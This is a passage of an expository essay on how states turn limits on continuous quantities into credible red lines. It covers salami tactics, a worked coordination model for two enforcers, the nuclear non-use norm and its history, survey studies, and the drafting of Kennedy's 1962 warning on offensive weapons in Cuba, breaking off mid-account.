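# Turning a continuous quantity into a credible red line

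## Why limits on a sliding scale are hard to enforce

In international politics, a red line is a demand that another party not do something, backed by a stated or implied threat. The phrase has had this meaning since the 1970s; before that, people spoke of a line in the sand. A state can draw a red line to protect its own territory, an ally's territory, or the population of the state it is threatening. As an example of the last, *Crossing the Red Line*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, cites warnings to a government not to use chemical weapons on its own people. Scholars disagree about the exact definition. *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship* (Kohatsu, 2022) lists four components: a situational threshold, a demand, a threat and a justification. It suggests that a line's strength depends heavily on having all four.

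Arguments about red lines tend to focus on whether a state would carry out its threat, but the demand can cause just as much trouble. Many things states want to limit are continuous quantities, such as the explosive yield of a bomb, the range of a missile, a stock of enriched uranium, or the capability of an AI system. These change by degrees, with no natural break. States can limit such a quantity by setting a numerical threshold, such as 150 kilotons of yield, or by using an act or category that is either present or absent, such as any nuclear explosion. The second approach is called discretizing, and the act that counts as crossing the line is the trigger. States used this approach repeatedly in the nuclear age, and several proposals for limiting AI now take the same form.

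An example from ordinary life shows why the number is the weaker choice. A landlord tells a tenant to keep the music below 70 decibels or lose the lease. The tenant plays it at 71. Nobody evicts a tenant over one decibel, so the landlord lets it pass, and a week later the music is at 72. When the landlord finally objects, the tenant asks where the meter was standing and whether a lorry was going by at the time. The tenant can also fairly ask why the limit is 70 and not 75, since nothing happens at 70 that does not also happen at 69. Now suppose the lease had said "no drum kit" instead. There is a drum kit in the flat or there isn't, both of them know which, and the tenant cannot creep up on owning one. (A determined tenant will start with a tambourine, and lines of this sort have their own version of that problem.)

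States have publicly drawn red lines on continuous scales. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon drawing of a bomb and drew a red line across it to show how far Iran should be allowed to go in enriching uranium. The percentages on the drawing stood for progress towards enough material for a bomb, and in the following days Israelis argued over what those numbers measured.

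### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

The landlord's tenant is using salami tactics, which means advancing in steps too small for any one of them to justify the threatened response. The term goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had got rid of his domestic rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami", pushing them to abandon one segment of their own party after another. *Salami Tactics*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the idea from Rákosi to the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied it to the Cold War. Schelling's intruder starts with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and enlarges it gradually, so the defender never faces the dramatic challenge it had promised to meet.

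Each slice is a small fait accompli, a gain made suddenly and without consent, which leaves the other side to accept it or escalate. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the idea with an armed criminal who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack to get it back (fait accompli). Altman's historical examples are Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, the Sudetenland in 1938 for coercion and Crimea in 2014 for the fait accompli. The grab needs no credible threat beforehand, and once it succeeds, the victim is the one who would have to start a fight.

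In the model behind *Salami Tactics*, the rival accepts a fait accompli when it would lose more by retaliating than it could save, counting both the influence already lost and whatever it fears losing later. Five conditions make the tactic attractive: retaliation would bring heavy losses, reversal is unlikely, the challenger loses little by carrying out the fait accompli, the rival has little fear of further grabs, and further gains are possible. A sliding scale creates several of these conditions because the loss from any one step is tiny, another step is always possible, and an uncertain reading lets the challenger claim it never passed the limit.

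A defender has to guess what will follow the first slice, and the challenger has every reason to present its aims as modest and its trespass as a mistake. If the defender knew what was coming, it should respond to the first slice, because everything that would follow is at stake. The record on territory is also more mixed than the popularity of the phrase "salami tactics" suggests. Single grabs are common. *Salami Tactics* cites Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. Long runs of slices by one state against another in peacetime are rare, with Germany in the 1930s and the Spratly Islands among the few clear cases since 1918. This may be because land is hard to divide into small steps, whereas yield, range and computing power are much easier to divide.

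### Four weaknesses

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger that tries to make unilateral gains and a defender that sets red lines to prevent them. The challenger wins by finding a weakness in a red line and taking as much as it can there without firing on the other side. Altman identifies four such weaknesses, all of them kinds of gray area. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, each to varying degrees.

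A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from nearby points on the scale, as with the landlord's 70 decibels. It is imprecise if it is unclear which acts count. It is incomplete if it blocks one route to the outcome the defender fears but leaves another open. For example, a state that forbids a suspect country from extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel but ignores uranium enrichment leaves that country a path to the bomb. A line is unverifiable if the defender cannot tell whether the other side has crossed it.

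A numerical limit can be precise and still be arbitrary. "No more than 150 kilotons" leaves no doubt about what the rule is, but 151 kilotons is not noticeably more dangerous than 149. Compliance is also usually impossible to verify near the limit. Making the number more exact solves neither problem.

In Altman's dataset of every land grab since 1918, two-thirds targeted a geographical gray area, meaning an island lying awkwardly between two states' core territories or a stretch of ambiguous border. Grabs in such places were more likely to succeed without a war. Islands are the extreme case. Altman counts 36 island seizures, 28 of them unique, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any case over that century.

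Two-thirds is a striking share, but it would mean more if we also knew what share of all borders and islands count as gray. States also quarrel more over places whose ownership is unclear, so some of those grabs would have happened there regardless of anyone's red lines. Land differs from yield or computing power, so the finding applies to other scales only by analogy.

In South Asian Voices, a journal of South Asian security policy, a review of Altman's later work objects that the whole contest assumes neither side wants to use force first. A gray area protects the challenger only if the defender is reluctant to fight. In 1999 Pakistani troops carried out a textbook fait accompli when they crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir near Kargil and occupied positions that India had left unguarded. India started shooting as soon as it found them, and Pakistan ended up giving back what it had taken,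 partly under American diplomatic pressure.

### Two enforcers and a limit of 100

Salami tactics cause trouble for a single enforcer, and two enforcers who have to act together face a further difficulty that does not depend on how small the steps are.

Suppose two allies have announced that they will impose sanctions on a third state if some quantity there passes 100 units. Sanctions work if both join in. If one ally imposes them alone, it loses trade and achieves nothing. Put numbers on this: acting together leaves each ally 3 points better off than standing aside while the other acts, and acting alone leaves it 7 points worse off than if both had stood aside. If q is the chance that the other ally will act, then acting is worth

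3q − 7(1 − q) = 10q − 7

which is above zero only when q is above 0.7. So each ally acts only if it is at least 70% sure that the other will. In general the required confidence is the loss from acting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting together, here 7 / (7 + 3).

Each ally measures the quantity for itself, with an error of up to 5 units in either direction, every error in that range being equally likely. Neither sees the other's reading. Now one of them reads exactly 100. The true figure is as likely to be above 100 as below it, and the same goes for the reading that the other ally has got. The chance that the other reads above 100 is therefore 50%, acting is worth −2, and the ally holds back. The same calculation for higher readings gives this:

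| Own reading | Chance that the other reads above 100 | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | −2.0 |
| 102 | 68% | −0.2 |
| 103 | 75.5% | +0.55 |
| 105 | 87.5% | +1.75 |
| 110 | 100% | +3.0 |

Each ally ignores readings just over the limit and starts to act at about 102.3. Both can work this out, so an ally that reads 102.3 knows that the other is also waiting for 102.3. The chance that the other will act is back to 50%, so the first ally waits for 104.5. The other ally can follow the same reasoning. Each round adds about 2.25 units, so five rounds take the working limit past 111, and the same reasoning keeps raising it. Announcing a limit of 110 from the start only moves the problem, because an ally that reads exactly 110 is again 50% sure that the other will act.

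Better instruments do not help much either. If the error were 1 unit instead of 5, each round would add 0.45 units instead of 2.25, but an ally whose reading fell right at the cut-off would still be at 50%. Only perfect measurement would solve the problem.

Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, prove the general version. With errors like these and no strong prior expectation about the quantity, no cut-off holds unless the confidence that enforcers need is exactly 50%. If they need less, they start punishing below the limit instead. In the paper's computer simulations, where more successful strategies spread through a population, the population ends up either always sanctioning or never sanctioning. Agreeing to treat every reading as a plain yes or no doesn't help, because each enforcer still knows how close their own reading was to the limit. A cut-off can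 hold more easily on a coarser scale. With ten possible levels and an error of one level, it can hold if the required confidence is between one-third and two-thirds. With twenty levels and an error of two, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, so allies who need 70% could not hold a cut-off in either case.

The allies could watch for an event, such as a launch or an explosion, instead of a number. In this example, each ally has a 95% chance of seeing the event if it happens, and neither ever sees one that did not happen. An ally that saw the event is 95% sure that the other did too. Its expected payoff from acting is 10 × 0.95 − 7 = +2.5, so it acts. An ally that saw nothing thinks the other very probably saw nothing either, so it holds back. Neither ally is ever left 50% sure that the other saw the event.

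False alarms complicate this. Hoffman and colleagues work through an example in which the forbidden act occurs 20% of the time, and each observer has a 5% chance of missing it when it occurs and a 5% chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. An observer who gets an alarm is then 79% sure that the other got one too, which is still above 70%. But if the act occurs only 5% of the time, with the same error rates, half of all alarms are false, and an observer who gets one is back to being 50% sure that the other did too. Acts that states draw red lines against are usually rare, so the sensors that detect them must almost never raise a false alarm.

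Enforcement depends on what each enforcer believes about the other's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says it aloud, they all know that they all know. In *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) give an exact condition for any two-player game of this type. Players who normally do one thing can switch to another in changed circumstances only if the change is "common p-belief". This means that each is at least p sure that it has happened, at least p sure that the other is that sure, and so on, where p is the confidence required, given the payoffs. A public announcement that each player hears with 95% probability meets the condition for any p below 0.95.

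An older result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme points the same way. They studied coordination games in which players get slightly noisy signals about the payoffs, now known as global games. As Dalkiran and colleagues summarise it, only the "risk-dominant" outcome survives as the noise shrinks towards zero. In that outcome, each player chooses the option that would be best if the other were equally likely to go either way. For the two allies above, with 7 to lose and 3 to gain, that option is to do nothing.

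The calculation assumes that enforcers have little prior knowledge of the quantity, which may not be true of real enforcers. If both already expect it to lie near some figure, an enforcer whose reading is far from that figure can infer that the other's reading is probably closer to it. One particular cut-off can then be an equilibrium, though Hoffman and colleagues find that even this cut-off breaks down in their simulations.

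The bigger assumption is that the payoffs do not depend on the quantity itself. They often do, since an ally may want sanctions more at 150 units than at 101. Suppose each ally gains an extra 0.1 points from acting for every unit above 100. At a cut-off, where the other ally is 50% likely to act, acting is now worth −2 plus 0.1 per unit of excess, which comes to zero at 120. The cut-off that holds is therefore 120, whatever number the allies announced. If the extra gain were 0.4 per unit, it would be 105. This weakens the conclusion considerably, because enforcers can share a limit on a smooth scale. But how much they care about the quantity determines where that limit falls, and a number picked for other reasons will drift towards that point.

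Thresholds also survive if the enforcers can bind themselves in advance, or if there is only one enforcer. Numerical speed limits work tolerably well because a single police force measures speed and the law sets the fine in advance. Allies can partly achieve this by sharing their readings. If a joint inspectorate publishes a single figure, a report of more than 100 is a public event, which mostly solves the coordination problem. The violator can still dispute the measurement, as the tenant does with the meter, but the dispute is now with the inspectors.

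### Acts in place of numbers

There are six common ways to discretize a continuous quantity.

- A ban at zero forbids the thing in any amount, so that nobody has to measure how much there was.
- A difference of kind separates one sort of thing from another, as the norm against chemical weapons does, whatever the number of dead.
- A place or border forbids entry to an area, however small the force that enters.
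- An event in place of a stock forbids doing something on an occasion, such as a launch or a test, instead of forbidding the possession of too much of something.
- A type rule counts every item of a type as having the capability that any one of them has shown in a test.
- A rule about declaration makes any site or item that is missing from an agreed list a breach, whatever goes on inside it.

A tripwire, which applies to places and borders, is a small body of troops stationed where an adversary would have to attack them to advance. It turns gradual encroachment into an attack on soldiers, which either happens or does not. Altman writes that tripwires are often the best policy tool for deterring faits accomplis, citing West Berlin as the precedent, but that placing one can itself be a provocation.

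Several of these devices work because they are focal points, which are options that parties choose without an agreement because each expects the others to choose them. This is why Schelling argued that limits in war have to be qualitative. Zero and a river are focal points, but a number like fourteen is not.

Categorical lines leave anything just short of them unpunished, however bad it is, and they also catch some acts that do little harm. A government that avoids chemical weapons can kill a great many people with conventional ones without breaking the norm against chemical weapons. Conversely, Hoffman and colleagues recall that Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that gas would have been more effective or more humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima, though the norm would still have forbidden it. They acknowledge that categorical norms are less efficient than a well-placed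 threshold would be if it could last. A stable norm is also not necessarily a good one. The same paper applies its argument to the Jim Crow South, where the rule about giving up a seat depended on racial category rather than shade of skin.

A red line can also draw attention away from the other side's goals, because the act that makes a good line may be a poor guide to them. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic, 2016) criticizes a preference for "tangible indicators" in arms control and argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused unduly on where to set a red line. It compares these efforts with Cold War debates, in which critics of arms-control treaties counted missiles and loopholes but gave too little thought to the Soviet goals that would determine whether the loopholes mattered.

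### Five questions for any line

Five questions sort the promising lines from the weak ones.

Enforcement depends partly on whether outsiders can see the act. They may see it through inspectors on the ground or with their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. The arithmetic above implies that all the enforcers have to see it. If one ally learns of a breach from a spy whose report it cannot share, it may be certain of the breach and still have no reason to expect the others to act with it.

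A rough test of a limit is to ask someone on each side, separately, where it lies. If their answers differ, the limit is imprecise. If they agree only because both have memorised the same number, the limit is arbitrary, and each side will expect the other to bargain over it.

A country can pose a nuclear danger without building or testing a bomb, and Iran is the standard example. Levite and Dalton (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, begin their study of the nuclear threshold with a television interview from February 2024, in which Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that the country had passed "all the thresholds of nuclear science and security". Iran had not tested or announced a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) accordingly treats it as a "threshold state" throughout the Middle East conflict of 2023–25, whose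 enemies had to reckon with the risk that it would build weapons quickly. A red line drawn at a finished bomb or a test explosion would not have covered that risk.

The act that marks a red line must come early enough for the enforcer to respond. A test explosion is easy to see, but by then the state probably has a weapon, and attacking it has become much more dangerous. Drawing the line earlier, at enrichment for instance, leaves time to respond but also catches civilian power programmes. An enforcer who thinks the agreed trigger will come too late may also decide not to wait for it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* lists preventive attack among the risks of nuclear latency, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites although Iran had neither tested nor declared a bomb. Such attacks weaken later red lines, because a red line implies a promise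 to leave alone any state that stays behind it, and a state that doubts the promise has less reason to comply.

Enforcing a red line depends on whether the enforcer still wants to respond once it is crossed. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, point out that an adversary can ignore a red line, which forces the state that drew it to follow through or look weak. Public threats can also provoke the target into resisting. The enforcer's willingness to respond depends largely on what a response could still achieve. If the forbidden act is a step in something unfinished, such as a base under construction, a response can stop the rest of it. If the act is complete and cannot be undone, the enforcer bears the burden of punishing it and gains nothing except, perhaps, a better chance of being believed next time.

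## Nuclear weapons of any size

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. These weapons are frightening mostly because of their explosive power, but the red line that formed around them is the use of any nuclear weapon, however small. Nobody negotiated this line, and in the 1950s the US government tried to get rid of it.

### A scale with no gap

The line needs explaining because nuclear weapons do not have to be large. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and no conventional bomb comes near that. But from 1961 to 1971 the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a recoilless rifle for firing a small nuclear projectile at Soviet troop formations up to two and a half miles away. Its W54 warhead weighed 51 pounds, and Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* puts the lowest yield at 10 tons of TNT.

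Conventional bombs reach the same range from below. In April 2017 the United States dropped the GBU-43/B, its most powerful conventional bomb, in Afghanistan. According to the Air Force Armament Museum's *GBU-43/B MOAB*, it carries 18,700 pounds of an explosive 1.35 times as powerful as TNT, which works out at about 11 metric tons. Russia said in 2007 that it had tested a larger one, as Collins (2017), in *What to Know About the GBU-43/B, ‘Mother of All Bombs’*, reported. Put in order of yield, the two kinds of weapon overlap:

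| Explosion | Kind | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| W54, lowest yield | Nuclear | 10 |
| GBU-43/B | Conventional | 11 |
| W54 test, 17 July 1962 | Nuclear | 18 |
| W54 test, 7 July 1962 | Nuclear | 22 |
| Russia's 2007 bomb, by Russia's account | Conventional | 44 |
| W54, highest yield | Nuclear | 1,000 |

A limit at 30 tons would therefore allow some nuclear weapons and forbid a conventional one. Unlike a conventional explosion, a nuclear one also gives off radiation and leaves radioactive debris. This makes it easy to identify afterwards, but does not explain why states should treat a 20-ton nuclear shell as more serious than a 44-ton conventional bomb.

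### Schelling's argument

In "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", an appendix to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling responded to people who thought of small, accurate nuclear weapons as just another form of artillery. They argued that if the effects are the same, there is no basis for treating the weapons differently. Schelling accepted that the effects could be the same but denied that this settled the matter, because he wanted to know how two enemies come to observe the same limit.

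Armies already observed limits with no physical basis. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border is much like the land a hundred miles south of it, and a Chinese soldier is no more dangerous than a North Korean one. Still, crossing a border or bringing in a new nationality changes a war. Borders have legal status, but Schelling pointed out that no legal authority forces a country at war to respect them. Armies hold back because of the likely response, which depends on what the other side thinks it would concede by doing nothing. If the Soviet Union had let Western troops cross its border without a dramatic reply, it would have conceded that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war, because there is no obvious place to stop beyond the border.

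So a limit gets its authority from each side's expectation that the other recognises it. Both sides also have reason to keep a limit if they doubt that they could find another. For Schelling, this shared expectation made nuclear weapons different. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, but everyone expects armies to use them when it suits them, whereas by 1960 both sides expected that nuclear weapons might go unused even where they would be tactically useful.

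As nuclear weapons became more varied, limits other than zero became harder to find. By 1960 the weapons came in an almost continuous range of sizes, and armies could deliver them in many ways against many kinds of target. A negotiator could draw a line anywhere on such a scale, so neither side had a reason to expect any particular line. Schelling concluded that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous", partly because this makes it easier to spot violations and keep one's own commanders in check, but mainly because a breach has to be overt and dramatic, so that whoever commits it knows that both sides may be left with no limit at all.

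Schelling proposed a test in which several people, without consulting one another, each write down a limit on nuclear weapons. They may limit the size, the targets, the number, who may use them, whether they must give warning, or anything else, and they may also choose no limit or a complete ban. They win a prize only if they all write down the same thing, so the merits of a proposal don't matter. Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others and that the rest would match few or none. A limit such as "under one kiloton, at sea, and only in defence" would probably match nobody else's.

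Schelling's exercise is a thought experiment, and he did not present it as proof that a limit would hold in war. Simplicity narrows the choice to "none at all" and "no limits at all", but it does not settle which of the two prevails. For nuclear weapons, the record of non-use settled it. That record began in 1945 and gained much of its importance in Korea, where the United States fought a large war without using them.

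Schelling made the same point more bluntly in *Arms and Influence*, a later book that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. "No nuclears" is simple, he wrote, but "some nuclears" raises the question of why ten and not eleven, or why an airfield and not the bridge beside it. Every target would make the next one easier to justify. Only a ban at zero keeps an adversary from starting salami tactics with a small step.

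Since the distinction rests on expectations, states can change it. Schelling thought they would strengthen it by talking and acting consistently with it, and that a test suspension, or even long negotiations over one, would probably help. He argued that a government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons should weaken the distinction in advance, for instance by using "nuclear dynamite" for earth-moving projects in poor countries. In *Arms and Influence* he added that such a government would have had a strong case for using nuclear weapons in Korea to set the precedent, even without a military need.

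### Attempts to erode the distinction

Dwight Eisenhower's administration did want that freedom. In February 1953, his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the distinction was false and that the United States should break it down. At a meeting on 31 March, Eisenhower said using atomic weapons in Korea would be worth the cost if they brought a substantial victory. When Deane Malott, a civilian consultant, wanted to use a couple of them, Eisenhower answered that perhaps they should, but that the effect on allies would be very serious. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he and Dulles completely agreed that "the tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being.

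Later that year, Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, told him that the State and Defense Departments now disagreed about what the sentence meant. In December, Eisenhower and Dulles told the British and French leaders in Bermuda that they planned to use atomic weapons if the Communists broke the Korean truce. Dulles reported "very stubborn resistance", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Winston Churchill predicted worldwide revulsion and feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against British cities. But in his last talk with Eisenhower, he seemed more worried about an announcement than about the use of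 the weapons, and advised him to plan for it without talking about it.

The last public push came in March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast held by the government on Taiwan. Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". A month later Senator Mike Mansfield called this a "dangerous new doctrine" that could lead to national suicide, according to Papers Past's *Use of Atom Weapons*. The United States had conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, but China did not invade.

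By then the administration was stuck. Calling nuclear weapons ordinary did not make them so, and only using one could have shown that they were, but the existing reluctance made that hard to do. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) suggests that Dulles may have seen Quemoy as a superb chance to end the taboo, because the targets would have been invading troops at sea or on beaches with no civilians nearby. He also cites evidence that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the same purpose partly in mind in 1954, when they discussed using atomic bombs to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Partly by luck, the Korean truce held and the Chinese stayed on their side of the strait, so nobody found out what Eisenhower would have done.

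President Lyndon Johnson ended the argument in September 1964, when he said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said nineteen "peril-filled years" had passed without nuclear use, and breaking that record would be a "political decision of the highest order". Schelling was struck by the reference to nineteen years. Johnson was treating past restraint as an investment by the United States, with each further year making the first use harder.

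Peaceful nuclear explosions were the "nuclear dynamite" that Schelling had described. Engineers proposed using them to blast new river beds in northern Russia, a canal to bypass part of the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. In his account, the decisive objection was that such projects would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously rejected a plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling never heard anybody bother to explain why. The two superpowers still carried out well over a hundred civilian explosions, most of them Soviet, before abandoning the idea. There is no sign that these made either government more willing to use nuclear weapons in war. The distinction between war and engineering may be strong enough to survive many civilian explosions,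 or the explosions may have been too remote for many people to notice.

Weapon designers challenged the line more directly. The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does relatively little damage to buildings. President Jimmy Carter postponed its production because of strong opposition. Critics said commanders would be tempted to use it because it was less destructive, and that this would blur what they called the firebreak between nuclear and conventional war.

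The same argument came back with the W76-2, a reduced-yield warhead of roughly five kilotons that the United States put on submarine missiles in late 2019. Supporters said that without it Russia might use a small nuclear weapon, believing that the United States would not reply with a large one. Opponents said that a more usable weapon was more likely to be used. The W76-2 has not been used in war, but a few years without use are weak evidence of its effect. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, argues that the likelihood of use depends on why states have held back. If they feared disproportionate destruction, precise low-yield weapons remove that reason, whereas a moral norm against all nuclear weapons would cover these too.

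### How much support the line has

Surveys give some idea of how widely the public shares such a norm. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. It described a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill similar numbers of civilians. In versions of the story where both strikes had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was 45%, just over half did.

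These results support Schelling in one respect. When the nuclear and conventional strikes had equal effects, four-fifths of people chose the conventional one, though people with no feeling about nuclear weapons should have split about evenly. But many gave up that preference when it had a disadvantage, which is not how people usually treat a taboo. The opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is a worry about losing a useful convention.

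Later studies used scenarios with more victims. In a 2017 article, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported asking Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. Respondents could continue the war and lose some 20,000 soldiers, or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A substantial percentage chose the bomb. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenario in 2024 with 2,957 American adults and varied the death tolls. Projected American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, though one version gave no figure, and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

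Support for the bomb grew with the number of soldiers at risk, including among people who otherwise opposed nuclear weapons. Support for the larger strike was significant even when only 100 deaths were projected. Respondents also cared about reducing losses to zero. A bomb that cut deaths from 8,000 to none won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers.

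The researchers then showed respondents both bombs at once, alongside the option of continuing the ground war. Some people who had been appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians came to support it as the "lesser evil" next to one that would kill millions. An arsenal with both low-yield and large warheads gives its owner much the same choice. A small nuclear weapon may look unacceptable compared with no nuclear weapon but moderate compared with a large one. The respondents were paid members of an online panel, however, and a president's advisers might react differently.

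Foreign publics may not be much of a check either. In 1950 NSC 68, a founding document of American Cold War policy, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that doubts would be more common abroad (Schwartz 2024). In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by another country. People were no more critical of an ally or partner than of their own government. However, none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents, unlike Churchill, had no retaliation to fear.

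All these surveys ask people to make an imaginary decision that has no consequences for them. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes and context. In a real crisis, opposition parties, allied governments and generals would be arguing in public, and opinions might harden or collapse. The surveys are more useful as evidence against the claim that most people find nuclear use unthinkable than as a forecast of what voters would accept.

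### A taboo or a convention

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the non-use of nuclear weapons rests on a moral prohibition. She holds that deterrence alone cannot explain it, because leaders came to see the weapons as illegitimate and this limited the options they would consider. Her strongest evidence is restraint towards countries that could not retaliate. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and Schelling could not recall any public discussion of the Soviet Union using them.

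The other reading is that states keep a convention while it is useful to them. Each expects that breaking it would make others more likely to use nuclear weapons, including against itself. This explains restraint towards weak countries too, because the harm would come later and from another state. It also fits Soviet military spending in the 1960s. Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet their government spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war bound to go nuclear.

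For Eisenhower and Dulles, the records from 1953 fit a convention better than a taboo. Neither thought the weapons illegitimate, but the reaction they expected from others restrained them, and that reaction was partly moral. The worldwide revulsion that Churchill warned of gave Eisenhower a reason for restraint whether or not he shared it, so a taboo held by some people can support a convention among governments that do not feel it. The surveys suggest that this moral support is weaker than Tannenwald's account requires, at least among Americans who believe that soldiers' lives are at stake.

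The two readings differ most over what would follow a single use. If non-use is a moral prohibition, a breach might bring condemnation and reinforce it, as the memory of Hiroshima did. If it is a convention, a breach would end the expectation that sustained it. In 1960 Schelling leaned towards the second view, warning that the main inhibition might disappear with the first use. By 2005 he thought either could happen, and that much might depend on whether the user had confined the weapons to military targets or to plainly defensive purposes. A small, careful and militarily successful strike could therefore weaken the line more than an atrocity would.

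## "Offensive weapons" in Cuba, 1962

President John F. Kennedy and a few advisers wrote a red line on Soviet arms in Cuba in one day, 4 September 1962, whereas the line against using nuclear weapons took shape over many years without any government announcing it. The Soviet Union had been sending military advisers to Fidel Castro's government since 1960, and its arms shipments had grown sharply that summer. The quantity at stake, Soviet military strength on the island, rose a little with each ship. Kennedy chose the presence of "offensive" weapons as the trigger.

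Soviet nuclear missiles were already on their way to Cuba when Kennedy announced his red line, and the shipments continued. Six weeks later, American photographs showed the launch sites, and the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

### Drafting the statement

On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed eight anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. Two days later McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, sent him an analysis that distinguished these weapons from surface-to-surface missiles, which hit targets on land. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Bundy thought the anti-aircraft missiles did not increase the direct threat to the American mainland, but surface-to-surface missiles with nuclear warheads would probably be unacceptable on military grounds alone. On 3 September Walt Rostow of the State Department told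 Kennedy that the shipments raised the question of "where and how we should draw the line".

Kennedy had little time to prepare a public statement. Republican senators were already saying that the Soviet Union was building a missile base and that he was hiding it. He had ordered the CIA to put the U-2's findings "in the box and nail it shut", but he expected them to leak within days. He secretly recorded the two meetings at which his advisers worked on the statement, and *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains the transcripts.

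The State Department's draft promised "immediate and appropriate action" if the Soviet Union placed a "significant offensive capability" in Cuban hands. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, objected that Cuba already had 16 MiG fighters and would soon have more equipment that people could call offensive. (The true figure was probably higher, since Soviet plans called for at least 41 jets by that summer.) Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, doubted that MiGs without nuclear weapons counted, any more than a torpedo boat that fired a few shots at the Florida coast did. Bundy said that fighters were defensive and that anti-aircraft missiles were "a stupid way of reaching Florida".

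McNamara expected the phrase to cause arguments over whether the Soviets had sent missile launchers, whether these had nuclear warheads, and whether the amount was substantial. Congress could then use the president's own words to push him into action that nobody had planned. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the president's brother, said that any senator could already ask the administration to prove that 16 MiGs were not a significant offensive capability, and then ask why it was doing nothing.

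Robert Kennedy wanted the United States to rule out specific things instead. He expected the build-up to continue, with something new in three months and something else in six, perhaps a submarine base or surface-to-surface missiles. He thought Moscow would find such a step much harder once the United States had ruled it out. If Washington waited and then attacked missiles that were already there, the Soviet Union would be almost committed to defending them.

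Rusk disliked this. He thought that naming missiles or nuclear weapons would create a panic that the facts did not justify, and that a general warning would let the Soviets change course without losing face. This is a serious argument for vagueness, but it depends on the other side wanting a way out.

By the afternoon Robert Kennedy had written a new draft, which said that Soviet aid was coming close to violating the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 that European powers should stay out of the Western Hemisphere. The president cut this because it would be "the subject of endless conversation" about what counted as a violation. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, added that some people would say the Soviets had already violated it. Dillon also warned against threatening to act if a particular weapon turned up in Cuba. The president said he would name ground-to-ground missiles.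 Dillon agreed that these were a strong enough basis for a threat, but he objected to the general term. "I don't know what an offensive weapon is," he said, and suggested someone might include tanks.

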